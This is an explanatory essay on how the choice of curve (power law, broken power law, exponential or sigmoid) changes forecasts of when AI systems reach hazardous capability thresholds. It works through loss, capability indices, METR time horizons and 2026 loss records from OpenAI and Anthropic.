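# How the choice of functional form shapes forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

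## What is extrapolated, and why the shape of the curve matters

Most forecasts of when AI systems will acquire a dangerous ability extend a trend. A forecaster collects measurements of past systems, fits an equation to them, and extends it to the date when it reaches a level that someone judges hazardous. The functional form is the type of equation, such as a straight line, an exponential, or an S-shaped curve. The parameters are the numbers set by the fit, such as a slope or a growth rate. Two functional forms can fit the past measurements equally well and still give dates years apart, because there are no measurements from the forecast period to distinguish them.

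### Four quantities

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training loss measures how badly a model does this. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Loss has a floor, called the irreducible loss, because part of any text is unpredictable even in principle, and more computing power cannot take a model below it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards, and he released OpenAI's own record. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence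 post* (2026) lists the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. It has a floor and a ceiling, and the usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%, because blind guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. Any single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for a long trend.

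Their remedy was a capability index, a single ability score estimated from many benchmarks at once. The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The underlying equation is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The link function $\sigma$, an S-shaped logistic curve, converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

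The index has no floor or ceiling, and no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying both by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by the same constant. Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to one benchmark. The published index seems to be anchored to two models instead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of exactly 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and exactly 150 for GPT-5, with no margin of error on either.

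The time horizon, a measure from the Berkeley non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it formally. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a given AI succeeds at a task drawn from those that take a human time $t$. This probability falls as $t$ grows, and the horizon at probability $q$ is $p^{-1}(q)$, the human time at which the success probability has dropped to $q$. METR uses 228 software tasks, and human engineers made about four timed attempts at a typical one. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 29% of the tasks, where METR uses a value supplied by an expert. METR's standard analysis then fits success probability as a logistic function of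 the logarithm of task length, which gives GPT-4 a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes.

A horizon cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit. In a note for METR, one of the original study's lead authors stresses that it is the amount of human labour an AI can replace at the stated success rate, not the time for which the AI can work on its own. The two are easy to confuse, but the AI usually finishes the work much faster than a human would.

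These quantities do not always move together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, explains that loss is independent of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the ECI at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the best such models improved overall.

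The reverse happened in 2026. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which can raise benchmark results while loss hardly moves. Whether progress appears to have sped up in 2026 therefore depends on whether a forecaster uses loss or a capability index, even before they choose a curve.

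### Compute or calendar time

The horizontal axis is usually either training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or release date. Compute suits a developer who is planning a training run and wants to predict how capable the resulting model will be. Turning that prediction into a date requires a second forecast of how fast compute will grow. Using release date gives a calendar forecast directly, but it combines the effects of larger budgets, better algorithms, new training methods and companies' decisions about when to release.

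Changing the horizontal axis from compute to time can change the functional form. Suppose that loss falls towards its floor $E$ as a power of compute, $L=E+AC^{-a}$, and that compute grows exponentially, $C=C_0e^{gt}$. Substitution gives $L=E+AC_0^{-a}e^{-agt}$, so a power law in compute becomes an exponential decay in time. If spending slows, the curve against time changes shape, even though the relation between loss and compute stays the same.

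Neither axis is used to estimate the ECI or time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR uses release dates only to plot its results, so the exponential growth in its chart is an observation, not an assumption of the method.

### Thresholds and crossing dates

A hazardous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a government judges that a system could do serious harm without stronger safeguards. The threshold crossing is the date on which a system first reaches that level. Forecasters want to know the date because safeguards take time to build. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Timing matters here too, because a developer that expects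 to reach the limit in five months has to run its monitoring research very differently from one that expects to reach it in three years.

The threshold and the trend are often in different units. The worry may be an attack on a power grid, while the trend is measured in hours of software work. Converting between the two is a weak point in many forecasts. METR's lead author reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and mathematics, and warns that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before handing them to an AI is worthwhile. Even if the curve is good, a 50% software horizon may therefore pass a chosen number well before or well after the feared ability arrives.

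### "Exponential" depends on the scale

Whether a trend is exponential depends on what is on the vertical axis. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially in hours, which is a straight line in log hours. An exponential fitted to the *logarithm* of the horizon implies much faster growth. For example, if the base-2 logarithm goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in equal time steps, the horizon goes from 2 hours to 4, 16 and 256 hours, which is a double exponential.

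The results of Ho and colleagues give a real case. Their capability score tracked the logarithm of the time horizon closely ($R^2=0.85$), with the conversion

$$\text{horizon}=\exp(3.69\,C-4.58)$$

The same progress can be linear, exponential or sigmoid, depending on how it is measured. The capability of the best models rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Converted to horizons, that gain is exponential, with horizons growing 7.6-fold each year. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty equal to the capability reached in year 2, it produces scores of about 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% in years 0 to 4, an S-curve that seems to take off and then stall.

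Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends this objection to every scale of AI capability, arguing that none has natural units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody can show that one more ECI point, or one more hour of time horizon, is the same gain in ability everywhere on its scale. The spacing of ECI scores comes from the assumed link function. For time horizons, Lewis notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, in which case exponential growth in horizons would reflect fairly steady gains in ability. A logarithmic scale does not solve the problem either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between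 tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Claims like "AI is improving exponentially" depend heavily on the scale used to measure progress. The scale matters less for the date when a forecast crosses a threshold. If the threshold is a time horizon of one working month, a given curve reaches it on the same day whether the chart shows hours or log hours. But the scale affects which curve the forecaster picks, because people choose the simplest line that fits, and a straight line through the capability index gives a different forecast from a straight line through hours.

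### A toy example

Suppose measurements at times 0, 1, 2 and 3 give horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Three curves are worth trying.

The exponential $H=2^t$ fits exactly. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, set to pass through the first two points, is $H=100/(1+99(49/99)^t)$. In the third curve, which is superexponential, the first doubling takes one unit of time and each later one takes 10% less than the one before. The doublings then last 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten units of time. This makes the growth hyperbolic, with $H=(1-t/10)^{-6.58}$.

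| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 hours | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 41 | 415 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 92 | infinite |

At time 3 the highest curve is 36% above the lowest. METR's lead author puts the usual error on a measured horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, so real measurements of this kind could not tell the three apart. Seven units later they give 1,024 hours, 92 hours and infinity. (Infinity here is a sign that the equation has broken down, not a prediction about any machine.)

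The three curves give different forecasts for when a threshold of 167 hours, about one month of work, will be reached. The exponential crosses it at time 7.4 and the superexponential at 5.4, but the logistic never does. If one unit of time is seven months, the exponential crosses about four years and four months after the first measurement, and the superexponential about three years and two months after it.

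### Form, parameters and the stretch of data

The toy example isolates an error of functional form, which the usual error margins on a forecast leave out. Ho and colleagues extended their straight line to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval is wide, but it was calculated assuming the line stays straight.

Errors in the parameters are a separate matter, and not all of them grow as the forecast extends further ahead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the toy exponential, an error of 2.3 times in the level shifts the date of crossing any threshold by 1.2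 doubling times, however distant that date is. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. At time 10, the forecast of 1,024 hours becomes about 2,200 if the doubling time is 10% too short, or about 545 if it is 10% too long.

Changing a parameter can also change a curve's functional form. In the superexponential curve, the 10% is a parameter. At 5% the curve reaches infinity at time 20 instead of 10, and at zero it becomes the plain exponential. METR's lead author describes a published forecasting model from the AI Futures group with a parameter that controls how superexponential the growth is. Changing it moves the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating its value.

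Two forecasters can also fit the same functional form correctly and still disagree because one started the fit in 2019 and the other in 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) describes this problem in a forecast from early 2026. The doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent doublings might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. The choice of window can halve the doubling time. METR (2026) cites a doubling time of around seven months in its original data for 2019 to 2025, whereas METR's lead author wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months.

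Straight-line extrapolations of OpenAI's losses can give very different forecasts depending on the slope. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the slope that Cotra and Denain fitted for the period after February 2026, and two years and nine months at the slope for the period before it.

The choice of which systems to include also matters. The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argued in late 2026 that this change came from OpenAI's models alone, and that Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. A change can also be hard to detect if the record is too short. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up in three measures but not in a fourth, for which Epoch had only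 about one year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to give much chance of detecting a break.

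## Power laws and broken power laws for training loss

Training loss is the quantity whose functional form researchers have studied most closely. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use the curve to plan a run that may cost hundreds of times as much. The standard curve is a power law with an irreducible loss:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-a}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The remaining term, $A\,C^{-a}$, is the reducible loss. $A$ is the reducible loss when $C=1$, so its value depends on the unit of compute. Multiplying compute by $k$ divides the reducible loss by $k^a$, so the reducible loss shrinks faster when $a$ is larger. With $a=0.15$, ten times the compute removes 29% of the reducible loss. Halving it takes about 100 times the compute, and so does each further halving.

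*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces this form to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues, who related the test error of neural networks to the amount of training data. Later researchers found the same form over many orders of magnitude of data, and then for model size.

A pure power law has no floor ($E=0$) and is a straight line on log-log axes, with slope $-a$. Adding a floor bends the line, because the slope becomes $-a(L-E)/L$, which shrinks towards zero as the loss nears $E$. The bend is slight over a short range of compute, so a forecaster can easily miss it.

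### Leaving out the floor

Suppose the true law is $L=1.7+0.8x^{-0.15}$, where $x$ is compute in multiples of the smallest run and 1.7 is the floor. A forecaster who does not know about the floor draws a pure power law through the losses at $x=1$ and $x=1{,}000$ and gets $L=2.5x^{-0.0335}$.

| Compute $x$ | True loss | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
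| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 100,000 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 1.57 |

Between the two fitted points, the curves differ by about 2% at most. A forecaster with several runs in that range and little noise would notice that the true curve lies below the straight line, but one with only a few noisy runs probably would not. Beyond the data, the pure law reaches the floor at about $x=100{,}000$ and then drops below it. At $x=1{,}000{,}000$ it gives 1.57, a loss that no model could achieve.

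The error looks bigger in a forecast of when the loss will reach a given level. The pure law reaches 1.80 at $x\approx18{,}000$, but the true loss doesn't reach it until just over a million, which is 57 times as much compute. If compute grew fourfold every year, the forecast would be almost three years too early. The forecast is so far off because both curves are nearly flat by then, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

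### Different fits, different advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted pure power laws to the losses of language models. They used these fits to work out how a developer should divide a growing compute budget between adding parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and training on more tokens. They recommended using most of the extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens.

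Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same kind of model trained on the same kind of text and also found smooth power laws. But they recommended increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the difference from the 2020 result mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a model's adjustments are at each stage of training. The 2020 team had not matched the schedule to the length of each run, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, which had used about the same compute.

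The gap between the two recommendations widens with scale. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 exponents give a model about five times larger than the 2022 exponents do. The fitted exponents differ because of a choice about how to run and measure the small experiments, and extrapolation magnifies the difference.

Hoffmann and colleagues also show where the law in compute comes from. One of their three methods fitted

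$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A_N}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. If a developer always divides the budget in the way that minimises loss, the equation reduces to $L=E+A\,C^{-a}$, with $a=\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Their estimates were $E=1.69$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, so $a$ is about 0.15. (The worked example above borrows these values.) The law in compute therefore assumes that the developer keeps splitting the budget well and does not change the training method or the data. A developer who improves the method moves to a new curve, with a different $A$ and perhaps a different $a$.

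### Adding breaks

Some measurements do not follow a single power law. Performance may stay at chance until models reach a certain size and then improve quickly. In double descent, increasing model size or training makes test performance worse before it improves again. Caballero and colleagues showed that a power law, with or without a floor, cannot reproduce either pattern, because on linear axes it never changes direction and has no inflection point.

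Their alternative, the broken neural scaling law, joins several power laws smoothly. The authors borrowed the idea from astrophysics, where such curves are common. The equation is

$$y=E+A\,x^{-a_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1+(x/B_i)^{1/w_i}\bigr]^{-a_iw_i}$$

Here $y$ is the performance measure and $x$ is whatever the developer scales up, such as compute, data or model size. $E$ is again the limit that $y$ approaches. $A$ sets the height of the first segment and $a_0$ its slope on logarithmic axes. Each of the $n$ breaks adds a factor with three constants: $B_i$ is the value of $x$ where the break occurs, $a_i$ is the change in slope there, and $w_i$ sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the equation is the ordinary power law with a floor.

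With a single break, the bracket is close to 1 when $x$ is far below $B_1$, so the exponent is effectively $a_0$. When $x$ is far above $B_1$, the factor is close to $(x/B_1)^{-a_1}$, which changes the total exponent to $a_0+a_1$. A positive $a_1$ makes improvement faster after the break, and a negative one makes it slower. If $a_0+a_1$ is below zero, the curve turns upwards, which is how the equation reproduces the middle stretch of double descent.

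A good fit to past data is weak evidence for such a flexible equation. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" acknowledges that, with enough segments, the equation can fit any smooth curve. The paper therefore tests extrapolation by fitting the equation to smaller scales and comparing its predictions at larger ones with those of four simpler functional forms. The vision tasks measured how well image models classified pictures of birds, everyday objects and other subjects after seeing a few examples of each class, as the amount of earlier training data grew. The broken law extrapolated best on 69% of these tasks, and the runner-up on 14%. On language tasks, the broken law was best on 75%, and no other form was best on more than 10%.

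The broken law's advantage varied. For one image network tested on bird species, the power law with a floor missed the held-out results by about 9%, the best earlier form by 3% and the broken law by under 2%. For another network on the same task, an earlier form that also allows an inflection point did slightly better than the broken law. Most of the tests also covered the region around a single break, and some of the data already showed that break. In one set of tests, the extrapolation reached more than ten times the largest fitted scale. That range is useful to a developer planning the next model, but forecasts of hazardous capabilities often have to extend much further.

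The equation's main weakness is that it can't predict a break from data collected well before it. In the earlier example, a fairly sharp break ($w_1=0.25$) at $x=100{,}000$ could double the exponent from 0.15 to 0.30, and the broken and unbroken curves would still agree to better than one part in a billion for every $x$ up to 1,000. No fitting method could recover the break from those data, yet the broken curve reaches a loss of 1.75 with 1/33 of the compute the unbroken curve needs. A very gradual break ($w_1=1$) lowers the loss at $x=1{,}000$ by about 0.0004, which is too little to detect in practice. Researchers can estimate $B_i$, $a_i$ and $w_i$ once a break has begun, but until then the equation gives them no basis for choosing one future break over another, or over none.

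### A Bayesian version

Caballero and colleagues' method gives a single best curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is risky when deciding whether to pay for a larger run, and that the forecast should be a probability distribution. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible curve, and raises the probability of the curves that agree with the data. The usual technique samples many parameter values at random and keeps them in proportion to how well they fit. It works poorly for broken power laws because very different combinations of parameter values can fit about equally well.

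They solved this by training a neural network to do the inference. They generated artificial scaling curves from the prior, added noise, and cut each curve in two. The network learned to assign high probability to the second part given the first. The trained network can take a handful of real measurements and return a distribution for larger scales in one pass, orders of magnitude faster than random sampling.

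The artificial curves either fell without a break, fell with one to three breaks, or fell, rose and fell again, as in double descent. The network therefore spreads probability over all these functional forms and numbers of breaks, which is a kind of model averaging.

Lee and colleagues report that their method gave more accurate central forecasts than earlier methods, and better estimates of uncertainty than random sampling or general-purpose networks of the same type. The advantage was largest when data were scarce, including in tests where the method chose which measurement to collect next. In one example, the last observations on a double-descent curve are rising. The broken power law extends the rise indefinitely, but the network can predict a later fall because it learned from its artificial training curves that such rises end.

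However, part of the network's training deliberately left out unseen breaks. When an artificial curve fell in several segments, the cut always came within the last one, so the network never had to predict a further break from a falling curve. According to the paper, almost anything could happen after such a break, and training on these cases made the forecasts vague and inaccurate. Leaving them out is sensible if the goal is to score well on typical curves, but it means the network's intervals assume that a curve now falling smoothly has no more breaks ahead. Someone worried about a sudden acceleration has to add that possibility separately.

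Lee and colleagues describe another ambiguity that turned out to matter in 2026. A flat stretch of data can mean that the loss is close to its floor or that a steep fall has not yet begun, and the measurements may be identical in both cases.

### From a law in compute to a trend in time

To turn the law into dates, a forecaster has to predict not only the compute for pretraining (the text-prediction stage that loss measures) but also how much better developers' methods will become. Let $q$ stand for efficiency, so that a run with compute $C$ does as well as a run of size $qC$ would have done with the old methods. Then $L=E+A(qC)^{-a}$, and the speed at which loss falls is

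$$-\frac{dL}{dt}=a\,(L-E)\,(g_C+g_q)$$

where $g_C$ and $g_q$ are the yearly growth rates of compute and efficiency. If the two rates are constant, the fall slows down as the loss nears its floor. If the fall speeds up instead, then compute or efficiency must be growing faster, or the law itself must have changed. A record of losses and dates cannot settle which of these happened.

Training has become much more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 per year. Their runs were tiny by commercial standards. They also had to judge the models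 on easy benchmarks, because losses are hard to compare when the training data differ.

Training compute is hard to observe from outside a company. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than $10^{26}$ operations each, and many used far less. A forecaster who put a tenfold overestimate of compute into a power law with an exponent of 0.15 would predict a reducible loss 29% too low.

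### The loss records of late 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss hardly moved after GPT-4's 0.91. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and 0.902 for o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, reached 0.876. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

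The flat years show how misleading a fitted floor can be. At the end of 2025, a forecaster fitting a power law with an irreducible loss to OpenAI's numbers from GPT-4 onwards would probably have put the floor just below GPT-4.5's 0.876. Within a year, OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. At the old rate of decline that Cotra and Denain measured, 0.022 a year, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years.

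Their two-segment fit, with its breakpoint in February 2026, works like a broken power law, but with release date instead of compute on the horizontal axis. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The change in slope is so large that there is little doubt it exists, but its size is uncertain. Few models were released after the breakpoint, and Techkoll reports that METR now says in an update that loss has been falling four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. One reason to expect such a range is that GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than the models released just before and after it. If a forecaster follows only the lowest loss reached so far, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and the slope after February 2026 is only three or four times as steep.

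The equation in the previous subsection shows roughly what a change of this size requires. With an exponent of 0.15, a floor of 0.5 and a loss of 0.88 at the breakpoint, the product of compute and efficiency would have grown about 1.5-fold a year before February 2026 and about 15-fold a year afterwards. With a floor of 0.6, the figures are 1.7-fold and 41-fold. The floor and the exponent are guesses, so these figures are not estimates. But growth of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year would be very slow for a leading developer, since Patel and Han's figure for efficiency gains alone is 1.9-fold a year. On these assumptions, the slow growth before 2026 looks at least as unusual as the fast growth in 2026.

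#### Could it be the measurement?

Some of the pattern may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz suggests that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so if tokens become 5% longer, an equally good model has a loss about 5% higher. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress in 2023 and 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall two years later.

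The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a sample of code even if they had not improved in general. Ivanov found little sign of this in 19 models with downloadable weights. Their perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and the relation between perplexity and capability was nearly the same for all three. However, OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than that of the models Ivanov studied.

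#### Two years of progress at once

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the jump. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then, OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. The writer calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming to have proved it, and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

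The flat stretch fits this explanation well. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's best models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, which barely affects loss. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had a bigger pretraining run and a lower loss. The power law relating loss to compute may have held throughout, and loss may have stopped falling over time because OpenAI was using its compute for things other than bigger pretraining runs.

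#### AI speeding up the research

The other leading explanation is that AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI systems, so $g_q$ has risen and may keep rising. The best evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably caused most of the speed-up.

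Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for extra research compute, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles it.

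Whichever share is right, a twofold or even threefold acceleration in research is too small to turn a fall of 0.022 a year into one of 0.156. Either AI sped up research at OpenAI much more than METR found at Anthropic, or there was a second cause. The comparison is loose, because METR measured capabilities and OpenAI's record is of loss. Pachocki's own forecast also gives some reason to doubt that AI was the main cause. According to Lorica, he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If so, most of AI's effect on pretraining is yet to come.

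#### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss record is a partial test of the two explanations. Other developers with similar tools should have a break like OpenAI's if AI-driven research was its main cause, but not necessarily if the cause was a backlog at OpenAI. Kaplan published Anthropic's record on 4 December 2026. According to 机器之心, it runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the loss drops sharply for the last of them.

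According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as one would expect if OpenAI had neglected pretraining and Anthropic had not. Neglected pretraining would not explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic, but AI-driven research or larger compute budgets might.

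The two records are hard to compare in more detail because each company measured loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.9 at one is not equivalent to 0.9 at the other. oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable. But the slopes are not fully comparable either, because they depend on $L-E$, and the floor $E$ differs between datasets. Comparing each company's slope with its own earlier slope, as METR did for OpenAI, is safer.

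The backlog and AI-driven research lead to different forecasts. A company can use up a backlog only once, so on gw's account OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly, at a rate set by its supply of compute and the ordinary pace of research. If AI-driven research is the main cause, the steep slope should continue or get steeper. Extending either of METR's two slopes therefore assumes an explanation, and the 13 losses alone are not enough to establish which is right. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful addition. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would account for the fall. If they lay below it, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved, although the chart would not show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements.

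A forecaster who can reliably predict loss still needs a second curve to predict task performance from it. oaoage reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

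## Sigmoids that turn ability into test scores

The second curve is usually a sigmoid because scores have a floor and a ceiling. One example is the capability index's link function, $\text{score}=\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))$.

A link function turns the capability $C$ into a score between 0 and 1 whether $C$ rises in a straight line, accelerates or stalls, so it implies nothing about how fast ability will grow. A sigmoid in time is a much stronger assumption, because ability itself then grows more slowly as it approaches a limit. METR fits a logistic curve to success against task length, but not to time horizon against release date. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this is because METR has seen no evidence that the growth of horizons is slowing.

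A plateau in test scores is easy to mistake for a plateau in ability. If scores flatten at 98%, the test has run out of hard questions, and ability may still be growing as fast as before. If they flatten at 60% on a sound test, ability has probably stalled, at least for that kind of task. Flattening at 90% could mean either, because mistakes in the answer key can lower the highest achievable score to about that level.

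### Steady progress, late surprise

The logit of a score $s$ is $\ln(s/(1-s))$, the logarithm of the odds of success. Under a logistic link the logit equals $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$, so steady gains in ability add the same number of logits every quarter. Suppose a score starts at 2% and gains 0.7 logits a quarter. The last two columns show the forecasts from extending the first two scores as a straight line or as an exponential.

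| Quarter | Logit | Score | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | −3.2 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | −2.5 | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 14% | 8% | 16% |
| 4 | −1.1 | 25% | 10% | 32% |
| 5 | −0.4 | 40% | 12% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 58% | 14% | 128% |

The straight line predicts 14% at the end, when the true score is 58%. The exponential does well for the first year and then predicts an impossible score. The ability grew at the same rate throughout. The score rises at a rate of $0.7\,s(1-s)$ per quarter, which is 1.4 percentage points when $s$ is 2% and 17.5 points when it is 50%. The same progress in ability therefore raises the score almost 13 times as fast at 50% as at 2%.

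Low scores measure ability poorly, which limits how much knowing the right link function helps. On a test of 100 questions, two correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.6% to 7%. In the example, that range covers nearly four quarters of progress, whereas the range for fifty correct answers would cover just over one. A four-option test is worse because guessing sets a floor of 25%. The first three scores become 26.5%, 28% and 31%, and chance alone can move a score on 100 questions by more than the differences between them.

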